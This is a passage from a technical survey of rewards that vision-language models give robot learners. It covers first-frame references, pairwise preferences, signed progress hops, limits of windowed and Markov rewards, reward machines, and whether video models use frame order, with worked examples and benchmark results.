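One way to supply some of the missing past is to keep the first frame of the episode as a reference. Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for this, which they take from an earlier method called ZeST:

r_t = (F(s_t) − F(s_0)) · (L(x) − L(x_0))

F is CLIP's image encoder and L its text encoder. The first bracket is the change in the image since the start of the episode. The second is the difference between the instruction x and its opposite x_0, such as "open the microwave" and "close the microwave". The product is large when the image has changed in the direction that separates the two instructions.

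Suppose embeddings have one dimension, with a closed drawer at 0, a half-open one at 0.5 and an open one at 1, and the text difference for "open" is 1. If the drawer starts closed, the half-open frame scores 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. If it starts open, the same frame scores 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The reference frame therefore makes it possible to distinguish two episodes that look the same from the half-open frame alone.

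Within one episode, however, the reference F(s_0) is fixed, so subtracting it shifts every score by the same amount. The same frame still scores highest, and a drawer that opens, closes and opens again gets the same score each time it is halfway. In episodes of fixed length, the subtraction doesn't change which policy is best either. Most of the effect comes from comparing the two opposite instructions.

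*Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?* (2022), which introduced ZeST, tested whether models could pick images that matched a goal from a collection of robot recordings, an easier task than training an agent. CLIP did best among the embedding models, with nearly 14 times the success of random selection in the harder of two settings. But this task doesn't require a score that rises smoothly as a robot works.

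Adeniji and colleagues plotted ZeST and two other rewards over expert episodes and found that all three were very noisy and did not rise smoothly. Their method, LAMP, therefore uses language rewards only to pretrain an agent, which is then trained on the target task with a hand-written reward. LAMP's main language reward comes from R3M, a model trained on first-person videos of people. R3M also receives the first and current frames, and it scores whether the instruction explains the change between them. Even in pretraining, a separate novelty reward received 90 per cent of the weight.

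LAMP sped up later learning compared with training from scratch, but this is weak evidence that its reward measures progress correctly. Without the novelty reward, snippets of Shakespeare prepared the agent for picking up a cup about as well as relevant instructions did. With the novelty reward, the relevant instructions were clearly better.

A newer method uses the first frame differently. Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, score a frame by

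Φ(s) = α · sim(s, g) − (1 − α) · sim(s, s_0)

where sim is cosine similarity in CLIP, g is the goal description and α is 0.7. The second term penalises frames that still resemble the start. Unlike ZeST's subtraction, it depends on the current frame, so it can change the order of the scores within an episode.

The penalty also rewards change unrelated to the goal. Suppose similarity to the goal rises from 0.25 to 0.28 while similarity to the first frame falls from 1 to 0.90. The first change adds 0.7 × 0.03 = 0.021 to the reward and the second adds 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.030. More than half of the increase comes from the drop in similarity to the first frame, and an arm swinging in front of the camera might cause such a drop too. If the task is to pick up a cup and put it back, or otherwise ends where it began, the penalty grows as the scene returns to its starting state.

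Zhang and colleagues compared this score with one from a pipeline in which a small generative model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, describes the frame and a text encoder compares the description with the goal. They took frames at 0, 33, 66 and 100 per cent completion from six successful robot episodes and counted how often the score rose from one frame to the next.

| Method | Steps scored as progress, out of 18 | Start-to-finish jumps detected, out of 6 | Time per frame |
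|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with first-frame penalty | 13 | 6 | about 5 ms |
| Captions, with the goal in the prompt | 12 | 5 | about 2 s |
| Captions, without the goal in the prompt | 12 | 6 | about 2 s |
| Captions listing only completed actions | 0 | 0 | about 2 s |

The difference in accuracy is a single step out of 18, far too small to rank the methods. The difference in speed matters more, because computing a reward at every training step requires millions of scores. The model's captions also sometimes described a peg as "partially inserted" while it lay on the table, and wording goals as actions led it to repeat them before the robot had done anything. The prompt that asked only for completed actions offered "No actions completed" for uncertain cases, and the model used it for every frame.

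CLIP had trouble with small objects. The peg was about 7 pixels long in CLIP's input image, so it could fit inside one of the 32-pixel patches that the encoder processes as a unit. The comparison also omits CLIP without the penalty, so we can't tell how much the first frame helped. All 18 steps go forward. Zhang and colleagues consider this acceptable because "episodes always progress forward from the initial state", but an agent in training drops objects and pushes drawers shut again.

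### Asking which of two images is better

Instead of keeping the first frame, a researcher can ask a generative model to compare two images. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, did this because direct scores from such models tend to be noisy. Their method alternates between training the agent and training a reward network:

1. The agent acts in the environment, and the program stores the camera images.
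2. The program draws random pairs of stored images and asks a generative model, Gemini-Pro or GPT-4V, which image better achieves the goal. The model first describes and compares the images, then gives a label. The program discards pairs for which the model has no preference.
3. A smaller network learns to give the preferred image the higher score.

The third step uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to convert scores into probabilities of preference:

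P(image 1 preferred to image 0) = exp(r_1) / (exp(r_0) + exp(r_1))

If the network scores the images at 2 and 1, the first has a predicted probability of about 73 per cent of winning the comparison. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible.

Each label is based on two images, but the trained network takes one image and returns one number. The images in a pair may come from different episodes, in either order. The label records only which scene is nearer to the goal, not how either scene came about, so this reward has no more temporal context than CLIP's. Wang and colleagues explicitly assume that success can be recognised from an image or a series of images. In three of their seven tasks, they made the robot transparent so that only the objects affected the comparison.

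The method beat the other automatic rewards on all seven of these tasks, while the plain CLIP reward solved only CartPole. On six tasks, the agent matched or exceeded one trained on preference labels from the true reward. Asking the same generative model for a score from 0 to 1 gave worse results throughout. On the drawer task, the network trained on those scores returned 0 at every step, probably because most of its training scores were 0.

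Label accuracy rose with the difference in progress between the two images. Neighbouring frames from one attempt differ very little, so these comparisons are least reliable over the short intervals at which a robot learns whether its last movement helped. The learned reward was also noisy along expert episodes, with many small dips. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) trains the policy directly on preference labels like these, without a reward network.

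### Signed steps between a before and an after

If the order of the two frames is part of the input, the score can represent the direction of a change. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, trained a model to estimate a signed "hop" from an earlier state to a later one. Let Φ be the progress estimate, from 0 at the start of the task to 1 at completion. For a change from state p to state q, the hop is

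H = (Φ_q − Φ_p) / (1 − Φ_p) if the task advances

H = (Φ_q − Φ_p) / Φ_p if it goes backwards

A forward hop is the share of the remaining work that the robot has just done, and a backward hop is the share of past progress that it has just lost. Going from 0.6 to 0.8 progress gives a hop of 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, and going back gives −0.2 / 0.8 = −0.25. If the task is to open the drawer, a frame of it half open followed by a frame of it open wider gives a positive hop, and reversing the frames gives a negative one.

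With hops between −1 and 1, dividing in this way keeps the running estimate between 0 and 1. To update the estimate, the program adds H times the remaining progress if the hop H is positive, or H times the progress so far if it is negative. Adding up raw differences could push the estimate outside that range.

The running total also carries some of the past forward, including errors, since each new estimate starts from the last one. If a robot stands still for 100 steps and the model wrongly returns a hop of 0.01 each time, the estimate climbs from 0 to 1 − 0.99^100, or about 0.63.

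Tan and colleagues counter this drift by averaging the running total with two other estimates. One is the hop from the episode's first state to the current state, which needs no running total. The other works backwards from an image of the completed task. On three real robot tasks, agents trained with the average succeeded 85 per cent of the time. Agents trained with a single estimate succeeded less often, at 70 per cent with the running total, 65.7 per cent with the hop from the first state and 62.5 per cent with the estimate from the completed task.

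The full system uses more than two frames per query, with images from several cameras for each of the initial, goal, before and after states. It was trained on about 3,400 hours of video in which people had marked the boundaries between stages. After the model had further training on one demonstration of each new task, agents using its rewards reached an average of 95.2 per cent success on eight real tasks, compared with 68 per cent for a baseline that used only a success reward.

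### Combining a score for the state with a score for the change

*VLM-AR3L* uses both kinds of reward. One network scores the current frame, as Wang and colleagues' network does, to give an absolute reward. A second network compares the current frame with the one 16 steps earlier to give a relative reward. The generative model only labels training pairs, so the agent doesn't wait for it at every step.

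The relative network takes two images and returns the probability that the first is better. The program runs it in both orders. If both answers favour the current frame with a probability above 0.52, the relative reward is +1. If both favour the older frame, it is −1, and otherwise it is 0. Performance dropped when the researchers removed this check, which filters out inconsistent answers about frames that look alike. The final reward gives equal weight to the two parts:

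r_t = 0.5 · r_absolute + 0.5 · r_relative

RingWorld, a small test environment, illustrates what the relative reward adds. The agent has to move clockwise around a closed loop. A score for single positions can't rise all the way around, because it must return to its starting value when the agent returns to its starting position. The agent trained on the absolute reward failed, while the one trained on the relative reward learned the task. But because a relative reward can be positive at every step around a loop, an agent can also keep earning it by circling a loop that isn't the task.

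On six simpler tasks, including Pass Water, both *VLM-AR3L* and Wang and colleagues' method reached 100 per cent success. Differences appeared in Minecraft. The table shows success rates in per cent, with standard errors.

| Task | *VLM-AR3L* | RL-VLM-F | MineCLIP | CLIP | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat Spider | 85 ± 5 | 53 ± 36 | 11 ± 9 | 59 ± 16 | 99 ± 4 |
| Milk Cow | 95 ± 0 | 50 ± 32 | 31 ± 9 | 37 ± 0 | 38 ± 15 |
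| Shear Sheep | 70 ± 10 | 47 ± 38 | 20 ± 0 | 40 ± 16 | 67 ± 25 |
| Hunt Cow | 52 ± 2 | 29 ± 22 | 9 ± 8 | 2 ± 2 | 58 ± 33 |

Each figure comes from three training runs with five test episodes each, so the smaller differences mean little. The gap to MineCLIP is wide on every task, but the comparison is not quite fair because the researchers left out the step in which the agent imitates its own successes. They also used MineCLIP's raw output as the reward, without subtracting the chance level. Fan and colleagues' success with cows had depended on that subtraction.

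The gain came from training a network specifically to compare two moments. Subtracting one absolute score from another worked less well, because errors in the two scores carried over into the difference. Looking further back does not explain the gain, since a frame 16 steps back is only one step older than the oldest frame in MineCLIP's window, and changing the interval made little difference to the results.

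Two frames in a known order can show the direction of a local change, which one frame cannot. They still don't show what happened before the earlier frame, unless it left a visible trace. For the instruction "open the drawer twice", the before and after images from the first opening can be identical to those from the second, and adding the episode's first and last frames to the query doesn't distinguish them. The model then has to return the same hop for both openings, although only the second completes the task.

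## What can a reward that sees only recent frames not express?

A longer window helps only while it still contains the event that matters. In the notation of Jiang and colleagues, the reward is r_t = Φ(V_t, G), where V_t holds the latest k frames and G is the instruction. Because Φ is a function, two histories that end in the same k frames get the same reward at that moment for the same instruction, whatever happened before. A larger network or better training data would not help, because the input lacks the information that distinguishes the histories. A generative model's answers may vary from one query to the next, but their distribution is the same for both histories.

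In the chest example, suppose half the episodes that end with the same view of the closed lid are successes. Any model that receives only those last frames will misjudge half of these episodes on average.

### Paying for an event while it is visible

This limit applies to a single moment, but reinforcement learning maximises the return, the sum of rewards over the whole episode. The reward model could reward the diamond's transfer when it happens, so it wouldn't matter that later frames show only a lid. Suppose the game displays both inventories while the chest is open. Φ can give 1 point when the last two frames show the diamond moving from the agent's slot to the chest's, and subtract 1 point when they show it moving back. The successful episode then has a return of 1 and the failed one 0. The agent gains nothing by taking the diamond out and putting it in again.

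This is a good objection, and it holds for any single event that the camera shows, even one that leaves no trace. The reward can therefore still work for training, but the problem remains when the model is used to test success at the end of an episode, where only the last window counts.

The sum has limits of its own, which become clear if we group its terms by window. Without discounting, the return is

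R = Σ_w N(w) · Φ(w, G)

where the sum runs over all possible windows w, and N(w) is the number of times w occurs in the episode. Nothing in the formula depends on when a window occurred. Two episodes with the same counts have the same return, whichever Φ the designer chooses.

### Order across a gap

Take the instruction "press the red button, then the blue button", and suppose that both buttons spring back. Let A be a frame in which the robot presses red, B a frame in which it presses blue, and 0 a frame with the arm at rest and both buttons up. With a window of three frames, the right and wrong orders produce these windows:

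| Episode | Windows, in the order they occur |
|---|---|
| 0 0 A 0 0 0 B 0 0 | 00A, 0A0, A00, 000, 00B, 0B0, B00 |
| 0 0 B 0 0 0 A 0 0 | 00B, 0B0, B00, 000, 00A, 0A0, A00 |

Both episodes contain the same seven windows, once each, so every window reward gives them equal undiscounted returns. In the first two steps, before the window is full, both episodes contain only blank frames, so the rewards for those steps are also equal.

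The proof works for any window length k, as long as at least k − 1 blank frames come before the first press, between the two presses and after the second. No window then contains both presses. For a sixteen-frame window at 20 frames per second, a gap of fifteen blank frames, or 0.75 seconds, is enough.

The blank frames must also look the same in both episodes. If the red button switched on a lamp that stayed lit, a single frame could show whether red had come first. Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, tested how much such traces help on a small grid where the agent had to reach a triangle and then a circle. They gave a generative model the frames of 200 optimal episodes in shuffled order and asked it to estimate the progress in each frame. Value-order correlation (VOC), which is 1 when the estimates always rise with elapsed time, was 0.54 with ordinary images and 0.88 when visited objects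 turned yellow.

### What discounting changes

With a discount factor γ below 1, the two orders can have different returns. Let a be the total reward from the three windows that contain A, discounted from the first of them:

a = Φ(00A) + γ Φ(0A0) + γ² Φ(A00)

Let b be the same total for B. The first event enters the window at step 3 and the second at step 7, so

R(A, then B) − R(B, then A) = (γ² − γ⁶)(a − b)

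If a = 2, b = 1, γ = 0.99 and blank windows earn no reward, the right order earns about 2.90 and the wrong order about 2.86. The designer can therefore favour the right order slightly by giving red a higher reward than blue.

However, this only encourages the agent to collect the larger reward sooner. It does not represent the rule that blue counts only after red. In a third episode, 0 0 A 0 0 0 A 0 0, the robot presses red twice. "A, then B" earns more than "B, then A" only if a is greater than b, and more than "A, then A" only if b is greater than a. Both can't be true, so under any discounted window reward, at least one of the wrong episodes earns at least as much as the right one.

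### Paying once and taking credit back

Now suppose the instruction is "ring the doorbell once". If the rings are at least k − 1 blank frames apart, each one adds the same set of windows to the episode. The undiscounted return after n rings is

R(n) = R(0) + n · c

where c is the difference that one ring makes. If the first ring earns a point, the second earns another, and no choice of Φ can pay for the first and not for the second. Discounting makes later payments smaller without making them zero. The designer can end the episode at the first ring, as Baumli and colleagues did when their model detected success, or have a separate program keep a record, as in the rule about new maxima that Nottingham and colleagues used. Either way, something other than the window supplies the memory.

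The proof about order also covers some lost achievements, which are conditions that were met and later undone. Let P be a frame in which a robot puts a book on a shelf, E a frame showing the shelf empty, and 0 a frame from the corridor outside. In the episode 0 0 E 0 0 0 P 0 0, the robot finds the shelf empty and later puts the book there. In 0 0 P 0 0 0 E 0 0, it puts the book there, the book falls while the robot is in the corridor, and the robot returns to an empty shelf. Only the first episode ends in success, but both contain the same windows, so they have the same undiscounted return.

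Subtracting a point whenever the shelf is empty doesn't help, because it penalises both robots equally. With discounting, the successful episode gets a higher return only if seeing the empty shelf is rewarded more than placing the book, and a robot trained on that reward would do best by looking at empty shelves. If the robot never returns to the shelf, no frame shows the loss, so even the complete image history doesn't determine the outcome.

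### Rewards that depend on history

Researchers in automated planning studied this problem long before vision-language models. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) consider a robot that should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody has asked for it. This reward is non-Markovian. A Markovian reward depends only on the current state or, in a common wider definition, on the latest step from one state to the next.

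There are infinitely many possible histories, so nobody can list a reward for each. Bacchus and colleagues instead write rules in a temporal logic that refers only to the past, using operators such as "previously" and "at some time in the past". The agent earns a rule's reward at every moment the rule is true of the history so far. The table gives some of their rules for a goal G and the window each needs if the frames show both the goal and the request.

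| Rule | Window needed |
|---|---|
| G holds now | 1 frame |
| G holds now and did not hold in the previous n steps | n + 1 frames |
| G holds now and somebody requested it in the previous n steps | n + 1 frames |
| G holds now for the first time | No fixed length is enough |
| G holds now and somebody requested it at some earlier time | No fixed length is enough |

A reward that sees only recent frames can express "bring coffee within ten seconds of a request" if its window is about ten seconds long. Without the time limit, no fixed window is long enough, because the request could have come at any earlier time.

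The theory of formal languages has the same division. *Subregular Complexity and Deep Learning* (2017) defines a set of strings as locally k-testable if one can tell whether a string belongs to the set from the pieces of k neighbouring symbols it contains, including markers for its start and end. The argument about the buttons shows that "A somewhere before B" is not locally testable for any k. It becomes easy to test if the pieces may skip symbols, because one then only has to check for an A followed at any distance by a B.

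*From Regular to Strictly Locally Testable Languages* (2011) describes how to get round the limit by encoding the strings with extra symbols, so that a sliding window can replace a more general finite-state machine. Parac and Ardon's yellow markers are an example, since they add the missing history to the symbols, but a robot's designer can seldom recolour the robot's surroundings in this way.

### A reward machine for "A, then B"

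The coffee robot only needs to store whether a request is outstanding, not its whole history. Reward machines make this kind of summary explicit. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines one as a finite set of machine states, with a starting state and possibly some final states, and two functions. One function gives the next machine state from the current one and the events that have just occurred, and the other gives the reward. A separate labelling function identifies which events occurred at each step in the environment.

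Their running example is a robot that has to fetch coffee and take it to an office. A machine for the two buttons works in the same way:

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for red | none, or B | Waiting for red | 0 |
| Waiting for red | A | Waiting for blue | 0 |
| Waiting for blue | none, or A | Waiting for blue | 0 |
| Waiting for blue | B | Finished | 1 |

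Given the sequence 0 0 A 0 0 0 B 0 0, the machine moves to "waiting for blue" at the third frame and gives a reward of 1 at the seventh. Given 0 0 B 0 0 0 A 0 0, it stays in its starting state at the B, moves to "waiting for blue" at the seventh frame, and never gives a reward. The gap between the presses can be any length. The machine gives the reward only once because it stops in the final state. In the book example, a designer could add a transition that subtracts a point and returns the machine to the start if the shelf is empty after the book was placed there.

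A window can also be written as a machine whose state is the list of the last k − 1 frames. With only three kinds of frame and a window of sixteen, that machine has 3^15 states, more than 14 million. It still can't do what the button machine does with two states and a final one, because its state records only the last 15 frames.

Reward machines have limits too. They can represent exactly the rules that a finite-state machine can check. "Open the drawer twice" needs only one more state than "open the drawer", but no reward machine can keep an unlimited count, such as how many times the robot has visited a room. Standard reward machines also can't represent rewards that vary at random (*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, 2025).

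More importantly, the reward machine depends on accurate labels. Toro Icarte and colleagues assume that the labelling function is correct, but a camera-based one will make mistakes. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the consequences with a robot that has to dig up gold and deliver it to a depot, but can't reliably tell gold from pyrite. If the robot mistakes pyrite for gold, a simple tracker moves to "go to the depot", and the mistake affects every later step. An error in a window reward, by contrast, lasts only until the frames that caused it leave the window.

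Keeping a probability for each machine state is safer, but repeated observations of the same thing can make these probabilities overconfident. Suppose a robot digs five times in a cell that it estimates has a 60 per cent chance of holding gold. Treating the digs as independent gives a 99 per cent chance that it has found gold, but if the cell's contents don't change between digs, the chance is still 60 per cent. Practical systems that track task stages, such as the one Parac and Ardon built with a vision-language model as the labelling function, have to deal with such errors.

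### Limits that remain when the whole state is visible

A reward can fail to express a task even when nothing about the environment's current state is hidden from it. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) assume that the reward depends on the true state and the agent's action. They define a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions, and prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

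The proof uses a task with two states and two actions, in which the agent must choose each action exactly once. For example, a robot passes through two rooms and must press red in one and blue in the other, in either order. The returns of the two correct episodes, red-blue and blue-red, add up to one reward for each button in each room. The returns of the two incorrect episodes, red-red and blue-blue, add up to the same four rewards, so the correct episodes can't both have higher returns than the incorrect ones.

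Another of their examples is "always move the same direction" on a grid, where the state is the agent's position. The reward for moving north from a square cannot depend on whether the previous move was also north. If the state also recorded the previous move, the reward could penalise every turn. A window of three frames would also be enough if each frame showed the agent's position. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes the findings of Abel and colleagues as limits on rewards that are Markovian in the same state space. A camera window differs from that state because it omits hidden facts but includes a few earlier moments.

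Abel and colleagues also sampled random tasks in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks were impossible to express, so the problem isn't limited to specially constructed examples. The share of expressible tasks fell as the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

There is still a good reason to use Markov rewards. Abel and colleagues note that the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length that a reward defined on arbitrary histories may be impractical to learn. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways to specify an objective and found none that was both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current methods. Reward machines can express some tasks that Markov rewards can't, but not every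 task that other formalisms can. Subramani, Williams and colleagues also observe that many methods for learning a reward implicitly assume a Markov reward, because the reward model takes a single step as its input.

### Why the policy needs memory too

Suppose the red button is at the left end of a corridor, the blue button is at the right end, and the robot starts in the middle. A reward machine now correctly rewards the robot for pressing red, then blue. The view from the middle is the same before and after the robot has pressed red, so a policy that receives only the current frame must behave the same way both times. If it always turns left, it keeps returning to the red button. If it chooses at random, it will succeed eventually, after some wasted trips.

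Bacchus and colleagues point out that the policy must now, in principle, map whole histories to actions, and that optimising such a policy takes a great deal of computation. They instead attach a label to each state that summarises the relevant history. Toro Icarte and colleagues do the same by giving the policy the machine's state along with the environment's. The reward is Markovian again in this larger state space, so ordinary learning algorithms apply. In the corridor, the robot needs only one extra bit of input to know which way to turn.

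When the events themselves are uncertain, the policy can't receive the true machine state. Li and colleagues prove that the problem is then equivalent to a partially observable one whose hidden state includes the machine's state. The policy needs either its own memory or an estimate of the machine state based on the history.

Many current robot policies lack such memory. Koo, Choi and colleagues (2025) note in *HAMLET* that most vision-language-action models, which turn images and an instruction directly into robot movements, use only the current observation. They gave one such model a compact record of earlier moments, and its average success rate on real-world tasks that depend on history reached 76.4 per cent, which they report as 47.2 per cent above the original. In *Non-Markovian Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Keyframe Chaining*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026) built four simulated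 tasks that depend on history and gave the policy selected earlier frames.

However, giving the policy memory does not fix the reward. A robot that remembered the whole episode could easily press red before blue, but under an undiscounted window reward it would earn nothing extra for doing so.

### Events that fall between two frames

Everything so far assumes that the camera frames include the event. When the frames are far apart, a short event can fall between them. Suppose an event lasts d seconds, the model receives a frame every D seconds, and the event starts at a random point between two frames. The probability that at least one frame catches it is

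P = min(1, d/D)

If frames are 1 second apart, a click lasting 0.2 seconds appears in a frame only if it starts in the 0.2 seconds before that frame, which happens one time in five. Robometer's frames are 17 seconds apart in a two-minute video, so a chest that stays open for 5 seconds appears in one of them about 29 per cent of the time.

One frame may not be enough to recognise an event. The model needs two frames of a drawer's movement to distinguish opening from closing, and the probability of getting them is min(1, max(0, d/D − 1)), where d is the duration of the movement and D is the interval between frames. If the movement takes 1.5 seconds and the model receives one frame per second, it gets a second frame only half the time. Missed events are also a problem for instructions with several steps. If each of two clicks has a one-in-five chance of appearing in a frame and the chances are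 independent, both appear in only 4 per cent of episodes, and a reward machine would give no reward in the other 96 per cent.

Unlike the loss caused by identical windows, this loss leaves a signal that still favors the right behavior. If the model gives 1 point for each click in the frames it receives, the average reward per click is 0.2, so clicking still earns more than not clicking. The signal is weaker and noisier, but more episodes or a larger reward can partly make up for that. When the windows are identical, the difference in return is exactly zero, so no amount of training will help.

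A longer window at the same frame spacing doesn't help the model catch the missed click. To be sure of catching it, the model needs a frame at least every 0.2 seconds, or five times as many frames. If the token count grew in proportion, each of Liang and colleagues' sequence queries, which use one frame per second, would need between 44,000 and 87,500 tokens, depending on the model.

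## Does showing the model the whole video solve the problem?

Showing the model the whole video solves only part of the problem. The model then has the frames that a short window drops, so the proofs about identical windows no longer apply. But it may still fail to use the order of the frames, or it may return a score that rises over time regardless of what the robot does. Researchers have found both faults, the first mostly in models that answer questions about video and the second in models that score robots.

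### Do video models use the order of the frames?

Much of the evidence on order comes from egocentric video, which people record with a head-mounted camera and which resembles the view from a robot's own camera. EgoSchema, a set of multiple-choice questions about three-minute egocentric videos, seemed hard at first. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (Zamani and Ziaeetabar, 2026) reports that the models in EgoSchema's original evaluation scored below 33 per cent, while people scored about 76 per cent.

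In *Omnia de EgoTempo*, Plizzari, Tonioni and colleagues (2025) later gave Gemini 1.5 Flash only the middle frame of each EgoSchema video, and it still answered about 51 per cent of the questions correctly. With one frame every ten seconds it reached 69.8 per cent, and ten times as many frames added less than a percentage point. A good result on EgoSchema is therefore weak evidence that a model follows events over time.

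Their own benchmark, EgoTempo, has 500 questions, such as "How many times does the person open the fridge?", about videos that average 45 seconds. The same model answered 9.1 per cent correctly when given only the middle frame and 39.1 per cent when given one frame per second. Part of this gap is by design, because the researchers discarded questions that Gemini could answer from a single frame. But even the best of the other models they tested reached only 15.7 per cent with one frame.

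Plizzari and colleagues then shuffled the frames, which changes only their order. Average accuracy fell from 39.1 to 32.3 per cent. It fell much further on questions that depend on order, from 42 to 14 per cent on which event came before or after another and from 36 to 12 per cent on sequences of actions. Each category has only 50 questions, so these figures are rough, but Gemini clearly used order to answer some of them. On counting actions, however, accuracy was 16 per cent with eight frames and 8 per cent with 64, which is discouraging for instructions like "open the drawer twice".

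Scores have risen since then, although the newest figures come from a different test format. *Incentivizing Temporal-Awareness in Egocentric Video Understanding Models* (2026) reports 45.2 per cent for a small model trained with rewards for temporal reasoning. In *EgoCaptioner*, Tang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had each model describe the video in writing, and Gemini 3.8 Flash answered the questions from the description alone. It answered 52.6 per cent correctly using GPT-6 Astra's descriptions and 23.6 per cent using Gemini 3.1 Pro's. A description leaves things out, so these models would probably do better if they answered directly from the video.

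Other shuffling tests are less encouraging. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) includes results for Qwen3-VL-8B, which belongs to a family of open models that several robot reward models are built on. On 105 questions about simulated objects that move and collide, the model scored 37.1 per cent with the frames in order, 40.0 per cent with the frames shuffled and 17.1 per cent with no frames. Across the study's models and datasets, 38 of 41 confidence intervals for the gain from correct frame order included zero.

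A model may not need the frame order for some questions, because shuffled frames still show the objects and their states. But the order was useful in *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026), where shuffling the frames greatly reduced the accuracy of specialised video networks. Qwen3-VL's score hardly changed, from 0.551 to 0.554.

Reward models share this weakness, at least those that grade AI-generated video. In *IsoVRBench* (2026), such models struggled most with faulty clips that reused the original's frames, either shuffled or with some held still. The nine models' rankings on five published benchmarks did not predict how well they detected shuffling.

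### Opening or closing

Models also make mistakes on very short actions when the competing descriptions are similar. *Do Egocentric Video-Language Models Truly Understand Hand-Object Interactions?* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces EgoHOIBench, a set of about 29,000 trials in which a model has to match a clip to the right sentence. Each trial tests the model once against wrong sentences that change only the verb and once against wrong sentences that change only the noun. After further training with its original objective, the egocentric model EgoVLP picked the right noun in 68.6 per cent of trials and the right verb in 40.3 per cent.

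The explanation resembles the one for MineCLIP and its cows. When the competing captions in training are "cut grass" and "pick apple", a model can choose correctly by recognising the object alone. EgoVLP's training objective counted "opens a drawer" and "closes a drawer" as a match because they share a noun. Xu and colleagues added wrong captions that differ from the correct one by a single word, and verb accuracy rose to 56.1 per cent. The same change raised another model, LaViLa, from 79.9 to 91.2 per cent on a test of distinguishing actions from their opposites, such as "pick up" and "put down", on which people score 92.0 per cent. So the training data caused much of the failure, and giving these models longer clips would not have fixed it.

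### Generative Value Learning

*Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) reports a different problem with order. When Gemini 1.5 Pro was given thirty frames from a robot video in chronological order and asked for a completion percentage for each, the percentages tended to rise steadily whether the attempt was good or bad. The model had apparently learned that later frames usually show a more finished task, so it could give plausible percentages based on a frame's position alone.

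Their method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), shuffles the frames to remove this cue. It works as follows:

1. The program takes thirty frames from the episode and puts them in random order.
2. It adds the episode's first frame as an anchor, because many videos, such as one of a drawer opening, are just as plausible in reverse.
3. The model writes a percentage for one frame after another, with all the frames and its earlier answers still in the input.
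4. The program puts the percentages back in chronological order.

To evaluate the method on many robots without hand-made labels, Ma and colleagues introduced value-order correlation (VOC), which Parac and Ardon later used in their grid test. For a video with scores v_1, …, v_T, it is

VOC = correlation between the ranks of (v_1, …, v_T) and (1, …, T)

VOC is 1 for scores that always rise, −1 for scores that always fall and near 0 for scores unrelated to time. An expert demonstration should make steady progress, so a good model's scores for it should have a high VOC.

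Putting the whole video in one query made a large difference. On RT-1, a collection of demonstrations by people operating a robot arm, GVL had an average VOC of 0.74, compared with −0.08 when the model received the frames one at a time. On 250 harder two-armed tasks, such as folding a dress, the median VOC was only 0.12. It rose to 0.37 when the prompt included one other demonstration of the task with the correct percentages.

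A low VOC can also indicate a failed attempt, since failures often contain repeated or aimless movements that are hard to put in order. On six simulated tasks, Ma and colleagues classified an episode as a success if its VOC was above 0.5. This classification was correct 71 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent when they showed the model the whole video and asked whether the robot had succeeded. Without shuffling, successes and failures had almost the same distribution of VOC.

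But shuffling also discards the order of the frames, which some instructions depend on, even though the model still receives every frame. The two-button episodes, 0 0 A 0 0 0 B 0 0 and 0 0 B 0 0 0 A 0 0, contain the same nine frames and start with the same one, so after a random shuffle the model's inputs have the same distribution. GVL's average score for the frame of the blue press must therefore be the same whether it came before or after the red one. GVL also needs a finished recording, so it is better suited to sorting old episodes than to rewarding an agent as it acts.

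### A clock with a perfect score

VOC has a serious flaw as a test of reward models, because a score can reach a VOC of 1 without using the video. For example, the score v_t = t/T measures only elapsed time, yet its VOC is exactly 1. Liang and colleagues included this score as a control in their study, and it had a higher VOC than every model they tested.

The flaw matters most when an attempt succeeds after a setback. Suppose that in a ten-frame video, a robot has a book on the shelf in frames 3 and 4, knocks it off, and has it back on the shelf in frames 8, 9 and 10. A model that returned 1 whenever the book was on the shelf and 0 otherwise would be perfectly accurate, but its scores would have a correlation of only 0.45 with time. A model whose scores kept rising after the book fell would do better on the metric.

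Ma and colleagues acknowledge that ordered frames inflate VOC and that VOC is poorly suited to repetitive tasks such as stirring or wiping. GVL shuffles the frames, which makes it harder for a model to raise its progress estimates just by following frame order, so a high VOC is more informative for GVL than for a model that receives frames in order. Later studies nonetheless used VOC to evaluate such models.

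### RoboReward and Robometer

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trained models to watch a complete episode and give it one grade from 1 to 5. The team chose grades after a simulation experiment in which agents learned faster from a learned progress score than from a learned yes-or-no judgment. A five-point scale worked about as well as a continuous one, and people find it easier to use consistently.

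Collecting bad examples was harder, because the large public robot datasets consist mostly of successes. Lee and colleagues turned successes into failures by keeping a video and changing its instruction, so that a robot putting an apple in a bowl might now be failing to put it on a plate. They also cut successful videos short, leaving the task partly done. This produced 54,135 examples. They added episodes from RoboArena, where people evaluate robot policies, which include some real failures.

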